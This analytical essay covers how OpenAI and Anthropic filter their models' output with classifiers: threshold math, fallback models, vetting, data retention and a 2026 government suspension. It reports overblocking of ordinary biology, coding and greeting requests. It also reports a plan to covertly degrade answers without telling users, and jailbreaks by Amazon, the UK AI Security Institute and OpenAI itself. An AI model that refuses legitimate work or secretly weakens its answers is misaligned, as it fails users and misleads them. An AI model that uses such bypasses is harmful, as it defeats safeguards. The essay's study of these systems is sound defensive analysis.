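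Both companies' activation-based classifiers need access to the model's internal computations. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains a new set of classifiers for each one. A customer such as the hardware shop, which receives only finished text through an API, cannot build a probe.

OpenAI trains its model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. It reports that its reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks, tested the whole system, including the model's own refusals. It found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 66.2% and 99%, so the newer model blocks nearly five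 times as many harmless requests.

This result is still below that of the top models on the test, which refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates, which describe ordinary traffic, where difficult biology questions are rare.

OpenAI has also tested its safeguards against people who could adapt to them. Four private firms were told which stage had blocked each attempt, information that an ordinary attacker would not have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI had access to the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits. OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place.

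A fault in a later model indicated more directly what the second layer adds. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that OpenAI supplied with its biology classifiers switched off. Earlier models had refused requests for help with evading screening even without them, but this version rarely did. Every version with the full safeguards refused the same requests throughout the assessment. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated model that refused them all.

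## Where to set the threshold

A provider that screens all its traffic still has to choose the score at which the classifier blocks an answer. This choice is hard for the most dangerous knowledge, because harmful exchanges are so rare that most of the answers flagged by even a very good classifier are harmless.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table compares two false-positive rates, 0.05% and 0.38%. The numbers are illustrative, though the two rates are similar to the refusal rates Anthropic reported for its 2026 and 2025 systems.

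| | 0.05% of harmless exchanges flagged | 0.38% of harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 50,000 | about 380,000 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 0.25% |

At the lower rate, about one flag in 54 is correct. At the higher rate, it is one in 401. The reason is easiest to see in odds:

odds of harm after a flag = odds before × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

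At the lower false-positive rate, a flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of harm by 1,900 (recall of 0.95 ÷ a false-positive rate of 0.0005). But the odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 53.

Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0% even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges, a rate about 50 times lower than the 0.05% in the example.

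### How costly a miss has to be

Low precision does not make a classifier useless, because the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. Let F be the cost of blocking a harmless exchange, M the cost of missing a harmful one, and p the probability that a given exchange is harmful. Blocking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a harmful exchange is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any exchange with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful, including those that are 99.9% likely to be harmless.

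The provider can't use 0.0001 as the threshold, because a classifier's score is rarely the probability of harm in real traffic. Developers often train classifiers on data in which about half the examples are harmful. If such a classifier is well calibrated on that data, a score of 0.91 means odds of harm of about 10 to 1. In traffic where the odds of harm are 1 to 100,000 before scoring, the same score means odds of 1 to 10,000, or a probability of 0.01%. A threshold of 0.91 would therefore flag some exchanges that are almost certainly harmless.

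The formula also shows when to stop lowering the threshold. Suppose a lower setting raises recall from 95% to 98% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. The provider catches 30 more harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 330,000 more harmless ones, or 11,000 for each extra catch. The change does slightly more harm than good if a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false positive, but it is clearly worth making if a miss is 100,000 times as harmful.

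M is very hard to estimate. Most people who get a harmful answer will never carry out an attack, so M is the small probability that one does, multiplied by an enormous amount of damage. If one missed answer in a million led to an attack that killed 100,000 people, each miss would cause 0.1 deaths on average. If it were one in a billion, the average would be a thousand times lower. Reasonable people can disagree by that much, and so want very different thresholds.

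### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. In the post's cybersecurity example, the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which may come from a defender. The margin extends the blocking so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at its release in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

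A wider margin catches more harmful requests and also weakens minor jailbreaks. Suppose a provider wants to stop every request that would normally score 0.80 or more, and an attacker's disguise lowers any score by 0.20. With a threshold of 0.70, a harmful request that would have scored 0.85 now scores 0.65 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.40, the classifier still flags it. The disguise then works only for requests that would normally score between 0.40 and 0.60, which are probably harmless. A disguise that lowers scores by 0.50 would get the same harmful request past both thresholds, so the margin offers little protection against a jailbreak that hides the subject completely.

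According to Anthropic, the best-known bypass of Fable 5 was minor. Researchers at Amazon prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts were designed to support defensive work. The US government took the bypass more seriously and imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model until 1 July.

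Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Closing the gap therefore inconvenienced programmers, even though Anthropic itself believed the gap had exposed no dangerous ability.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted this approach because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes to a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Anthropic's most capable models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic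 had not trained them for the task.

The same biology skills that help develop a medicine could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a request alone may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose development involved isolating toxic components of snake venom. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Anthropic therefore blocked it from answering almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model.

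Anthropic revised the classifier on 6 August. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests across its products, biology requests went to the less capable model about 85% less often.

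Raising the old classifier's threshold would have reduced false positives but let through more harmful requests. Retraining can improve how the classifier ranks requests, so that a question about a blood test scores well below one about modifying a virus. The provider can then reduce false positives without necessarily missing more harmful requests.

After the revision, Fable 5 could interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical questions. It still passed on requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

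Readers cannot tell from the 85% figure whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the launch version sent 100,000 biology requests to the less capable model, 100 of them harmful, and the revised version sends 15,000, a drop of 85%. If the revised version also missed 50 of the harmful requests that the old one caught, it would send 14,950, a drop of 85.05%. Harmful requests are so rare that catching half as many barely changes the number of fallbacks. Anthropic's post does not give a miss rate.

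### What users could not ask

The early complaints were about questions that no reasonable policy would forbid. "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model in a test described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though it got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. After the model returned in July, users posted screenshots of blocked questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). They saw a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now".

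Some scientists could hardly use the model. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, told reporters he could not write "hello" without a refusal, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. He suspected his earlier conversations about biology were the cause. The technology site Silicon Canals describes a similar case at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation's global health division, where the filter fired in new sessions that contained only the word "Hello".

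Unutmaz's explanation is plausible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results. The biology filter was so broad that it could block a biologist's greeting because of what was in their files.

Security researchers and programmers had similar problems. One complained that "even asking for a code review" set off the safeguards, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. *False Positives*, from it-daily, describes blocks triggered by words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in C, C++ and Rust projects. Both are ordinary programming terms, and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword. A classifier that reacts to them is relying on vocabulary, the same weakness that benchmark tests have found in guard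 models.

Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That average can hide frequent interruptions for people who work in biology or security, because it includes everyone who never asks about those subjects. If 1% of users are biologists and the filter interrupts every one of their sessions, they add only about one percentage point to the overall fallback rate.

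Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, also accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk while publishing little evidence of its models' competence in biology. The biologist fears that such claims will invite heavy regulation and slow the search for new treatments. The virus-shell test partly answers this criticism because it shows a relevant skill. But predicting one property of a virus is far from building a weapon, so the test alone cannot justify blocking most of biology.

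### Release now or release later

Anthropic replied that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz defends the choice on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the alternative to a model that switches to the older Opus in 5% of cases was to have Opus 100% of the time.

This argument is convincing for most users. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet got a better model two months earlier. Even a biologist usually got an answer from Opus, which everyone would have had to keep using if the release had been delayed. The argument is weaker where the filter blocked requests unrelated to biology or interrupted work in progress. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions reports of sessions stopping mid-task.

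The reply also depends on the assumption that nothing better was available in June. The August revision appeared 58 days after launch, which supports Anthropic's estimate of the delay, but a simpler exception, such as one for school biology, might have been ready sooner.

Anthropic also tried a hidden safeguard. It initially planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers to requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. After protests, it switched to visible fallbacks. In an explanation quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause few false positives. Anthropic conceded that it had made the wrong trade-off. Some of the overblocking therefore results from being open with users, because an attacker can also learn from each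 visible block where the boundary lies.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeats the 85% reduction reported in August, which is measured against the original launch and is not a further reduction. The September wording is narrower, describing harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine rather than all biology fallbacks.

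The larger change in Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits. Anthropic had previously treated such requests as ambiguous and deliberately blocked them.

In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If this biology reduction can be combined with the earlier one, about 9 blocks remain for every 100 at launch. This is a rough estimate, because the tests were separate and users' requests may have changed. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, and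 Anthropic considers its safeguards as robust as before.

These figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic uses "false positive" in two senses. In its August post, the term includes harmless requests that fall within the safety margin. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it means uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under the second definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question does not count as a false positive, because the rules call for blocking it. A provider can then lower its false-positive rate by widening the list of things it means to block, as well as by improving the classifier.

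Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that life scientists who pass a check can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards adapted to research. The base-rate calculation supports a higher threshold for these users, because if vetting makes harmful requests ten times rarer, the odds that a flag is correct also fall tenfold.

### Who pays for each mistake

False positives affect users first, and users sometimes pay for them. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for Fable 5 and 5.1 requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point. It justifies the difference by saying that false-positive rates are lowest in biology and the other categories it charges for. That may be true under the narrower definition, which excludes blocks that Anthropic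 intended, but a toxicologist with a legitimate request still pays for those blocks.

Some of the harm from these interventions falls on the provider. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Patients may also be harmed if blocked questions slow research, though nobody can identify a treatment that was delayed this way.

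When a classifier misses harmful output, the people hurt are mainly not customers and had no say in the threshold. The provider risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but these losses could amount to only a fraction of the harm from a biological attack. Competition therefore encourages companies to set thresholds too high. Complaints add to this pressure because they come from legitimate users who were blocked, such as biologists posting screenshots, and not from attackers who got through. Governments can push for lower thresholds, as the export controls showed, but they too were reacting to one visible case. Neither screenshots nor a single bypass can show how often a classifier fails.

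### Misses that nobody can count

An outsider can estimate some false positives by sending harmless questions and counting the blocks. Estimating misses in real traffic is much harder, even for the provider. In the example at the start of this section, the 50 missed exchanges are among almost 100 million that the classifier did not flag. Reviewers would have to read about two million of these, chosen at random, to expect to find one miss.

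Reviewers would learn almost nothing from a smaller sample. If they read 100,000 unflagged exchanges and found no harm, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 were harmful. Across all the traffic, that rate would allow up to 3,000 misses, three times the total number of harmful exchanges in the example. Reviewers can find more by reading exchanges that score just below the threshold, but they will miss the harmful ones that score far below it.

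Providers therefore measure recall on synthetic examples and deliberate attacks. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic reported that testers in an external reward programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Such tests can prove that a weakness exists and indicate how much effort it takes to find, but they cannot measure what share of real harmful requests gets through, because nobody knows how closely the testers resemble real attackers.

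Strict thresholds also make outside testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older model. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

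## What providers do after a flag

After a classifier flags an exchange, the provider must decide what to do about the exchange and the user. Each option burdens harmless users in some way and doesn't fully stop attackers.

| Response | What a harmless user loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The answer | Rephrase and try again |
| Cut the answer off | The rest of the answer | Use the part already shown |
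| Hand the request to a weaker model | Some quality | Use the weaker model's answer |
| Record the exchange for review | Privacy | Act before anyone reads the record |
| Restrict the account | Access to the service | Open another account |
| Admit vetted users to a less filtered version | Time and privacy during the check | Pose as a legitimate user or take over an account |

Providers combine these responses. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, for example, pause a suspicious answer and end it if a second check confirms the harm. Anthropic has used nearly all of these responses on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released together on 9 June 2026.

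### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Mythos runs without some of these classifiers, and only vetted organisations can use it.

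The additional classifiers cover a narrow range of harms. Anthropic tested both versions on harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own apps, Fable gave harmless responses to 96.9% of them and Mythos to 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error. For most kinds of harm, Fable therefore seems to depend on the same refusal training as Mythos.

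When a classifier flags a request in one of Claude's apps, the software passes it to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user which model answered. Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal by default, along with the category that caused it. They can resend the request to another model or turn on an automatic fallback. If the hardware shop runs its chatbot on Fable and a customer's question about resetting an electronic lock triggers the cybersecurity classifier, the customer gets no answer unless the shop has set up one of these options.

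### How much a fallback takes away

For a harmless user, an answer from a weaker model is usually much better than none, so the provider can set a stricter threshold. In the earlier example, a miss was 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless exchange, and blocking made sense above a 0.01% chance of harm. If a fallback is only a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, using it makes sense above a 0.001% chance. This helps explain how Anthropic could justify diverting most requests about biology and chemistry at launch.

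The calculation assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker nothing useful. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 without safeguards, the gap between the models varied greatly by task.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit, starting from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |
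| Complete the stages of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and use it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

An attacker who gets Opus instead of Mythos loses most of the ability to write Firefox exploits but can still reproduce known flaws almost as well. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but they are weaker than Fable's. In another Anthropic test, an automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short offensive tasks and Fable to complete 5%. The fallback's safety therefore depends much more on Opus being less capable than on its being hard to misuse.

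A flag may also come late in a long task. In the test with Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts after an average of 27 turns. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress on its cybersecurity tests when a flag ended the attempt, so the model had probably spent those turns on preparation. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these tests.

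Anthropic's launch figure for fallbacks, less than 5% of sessions, counts each affected session once, however many questions Opus answers in it, so it doesn't show what share of requests went to Opus. Help Net Security reports that by November, flagged biology requests on Fable 5.2 went to the newer Opus 5. Cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. A stronger fallback model gives wrongly flagged users better answers but may also give attackers more help, so Anthropic has to weigh these effects for each subject whenever it replaces the model.

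### Four categories of cybersecurity use

After Fable returned to service in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known legitimate users |
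| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allow |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, although some, such as techniques for avoiding detection, are also part of defensive work. For high-risk dual use, the decisive difference in Anthropic's view is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A company may pay a tester to break into its network, and the tester's request can be identical to an attacker's. A classifier cannot verify the tester's contract from the text of a conversation, so a better one would not solve this problem.

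The boundary between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws also depends on other companies' models. If several widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to find it too, so that defenders can fix it. This rule would be hard for a classifier to apply, because it would have to predict what other models could find in code it has just received. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a simpler rule that lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

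### Stored records and restricted accounts

A single flag is weak grounds for judging a person. With the hypothetical classifier from the discussion of thresholds, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 1,900, but only to about 1 to 53. A second flag on the same account would raise the odds to about 36 to 1 in favour of harm if it were independent of the first.

A virologist may trigger the biology classifier every day for the same innocent reason, so closing accounts after a fixed number of flags would remove many of the legitimate users whom the filter already inconveniences most. To distinguish the virologist from an attacker, a person or a slower automatic system has to examine the account's requests over time, which means the provider must store conversations.

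When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who use the models through other cloud companies. It promised to log all human access to the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. Anthropic uses the records to find attacks spread over many requests, study new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. Keeping only flagged exchanges would not be enough, because the classifier does not flag successful jailbreaks.

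Many businesses objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns customers that safety monitoring could now lead to government visibility. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September, after what an Anthropic executive described as hundreds of hours of work with customers. Conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, where automatic monitoring checks them without requiring Anthropic's staff to read them.

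In November, this system was still in a private test with customers such as Salesforce and Stripe. Eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 with no data retention until they adopted the new system, while the 30-day rule still applied to everyone else. The new system protects privacy better, but it probably makes unfamiliar attacks harder to investigate. Automatic monitoring can look for known patterns, whereas studying a new jailbreak may require someone to reread old conversations. Anthropic would presumably need the customer's cooperation for that, and a customer with no retention may have no conversations left.

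### Access for vetted users

Vetting gives the provider information that no classifier can get from a request. Anthropic first used vetting for this class of model in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and makers of critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing. In early June, the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). These partners then received Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cybersecurity safeguards in place.

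Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability limited to 200 organisations barely helps the industry, and that defenders can keep pace with attackers only if everyone can check their own code. This is a good argument for wide access, but Fable 5 gave unvetted defenders less than Boehm hoped for because its classifiers blocked the most advanced searches for vulnerabilities. For those searches, defenders got Opus 4.8, which they already had.

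Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos in two ways. Organisations can apply through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, the latter developed in coordination with the US government, as The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a company's code and suggest repairs, without joining the cybersecurity programme. This gives them some of the model's defensive ability, but only for the tasks the product performs.

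OpenAI has a model called GPT-6 Cyber that can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Less filtered versions depend more on the model's own refusals, which have not improved in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. An attacker who took over a vetted account would therefore face fewer classifiers and a model somewhat easier to persuade.

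### Safeguards that users could not see

Unlike the other safeguards, Anthropic's safeguard that weakened Fable 5's answers about developing frontier language models operated without notice to users. Its targets included systems for a model's main training, training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

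Anthropic's reason for the restriction was that Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems faster, possibly without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also affect people willing to break the terms. Hiding the barrier could also make it harder to get around. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, tries another approach whenever Fable blocks it, but it would have had no clear signal to do so if Fable had instead returned a plausible but poor answer.

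Legitimate researchers who got bad advice would also have had no way to tell whether Fable had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Critics quoted by Understanding AI worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The policy would have affected a small share of traffic, but this did little to reassure these critics because AI researchers would have made most of the affected requests.

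Anthropic apologised on 10 June, the day after launch, and announced that flagged requests would instead fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that developers using the API would also receive a reason for each refusal. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

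Making the safeguard visible did not answer the objection that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about accelerating AI should instead stop using its leading model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, since by definition the frontier would then not advance. That is true only while the others remain behind, because a competitor that used the model to overtake Anthropic would advance the frontier. But Howard's criticism of the original policy is still strong, because restricting only outsiders slows the field less than restricting the leader too, and it increases the leader's advantage.

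For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also limited some of these abilities during training, including optimising code for AI chips and improving the design of language models. It reports that both models perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas, with no loss in related skills such as programming. If a model lacks an ability, no classifier is needed to block it, but vetted users can't use it either.

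### The suspension of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

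The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The government did not explain its specific concern in its letter, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic objected to withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

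In its later account, Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic considered the behaviour to be routine defensive work that Fable blocked only because of its wide safety margin.

These comparisons are good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers little new help. They are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a technique that produces ordinary results in one test might produce more dangerous ones in another. Anthropic also ran the comparisons itself, although it reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. The government had to act before this review existed, which makes its caution easier to understand but does not excuse its failure to give Anthropic details.

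Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. However, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within a few hours that produced answers to single offensive questions, including questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute warned that these interim results do not measure how robust Fable is compared with other models. The results still seem more worrying than the published details of Amazon's report, because they include several steps of an attack.

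The reward programme behind Anthropic's launch claim of more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is less direct evidence about Fable because most of the attempts were against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. In the public part, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and found two jailbreaks, each limited to a single task. The private part, a competition, tested Fable with only about 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which would help a real attacker.

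While the models were offline, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress". Vetted users thus regained access to the less filtered version before the public regained access to the more filtered one, which suggests that the government cared at least as much about who used the model as about the filter.

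The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic says the center judged the safeguards favourably. Fable returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the situation a fragile truce. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

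### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates each cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
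| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | An attack works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but cannot lower it.

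Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's bypass would rank at or near the bottom of the scale by this standard, even if other people could easily have found the bypass.

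The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to existing risks. So if one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less severe on the scale, even though the world has become more dangerous. The scale helps a developer decide what to repair first, but a government concerned about the total risk may need a different measure.

Adding up the scores can also hide important differences. A secret technique that gives experts enormous help with one task could score 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else, the same total as a technique that scores 1 on all four criteria. Anthropic's rule that reviewers can raise a level covers such cases, but it relies on the judgement that the scale was meant to make more consistent. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, so outside reviewers would make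 the results more credible.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also set up a programme for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable. In the September system card, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical severity" refers to the draft scale, this statement excludes only CJS-4 jailbreaks, and there could still be jailbreaks at CJS-3, the level Anthropic calls high.

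## Harm that a filter cannot see in the text

A developer can retrain a classifier after someone finds a jailbreak, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But even with the best training, a classifier would miss some harm, because the text it sees does not always contain enough information to reveal it. An answer may be disguised in a way that only the user can undo, or it may be one harmless piece of a plan whose other pieces are in other conversations. Researchers have tried to prove how serious these limits are, but their proofs rest on assumptions that real attackers only partly meet.

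### Copies that are not word for word

The simplest output filter blocks text that matches a stored list. Developers may want such a filter because language models sometimes copy passages exactly from their training data, and those passages may be private or under copyright. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built one in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the last ten tokens, including the new one, would match a sequence from the training data. If they would, the model has to choose another token. The filter never misses a sequence on its list, and the list for 800 gigabytes of training text took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it left out sequences that occur just once.

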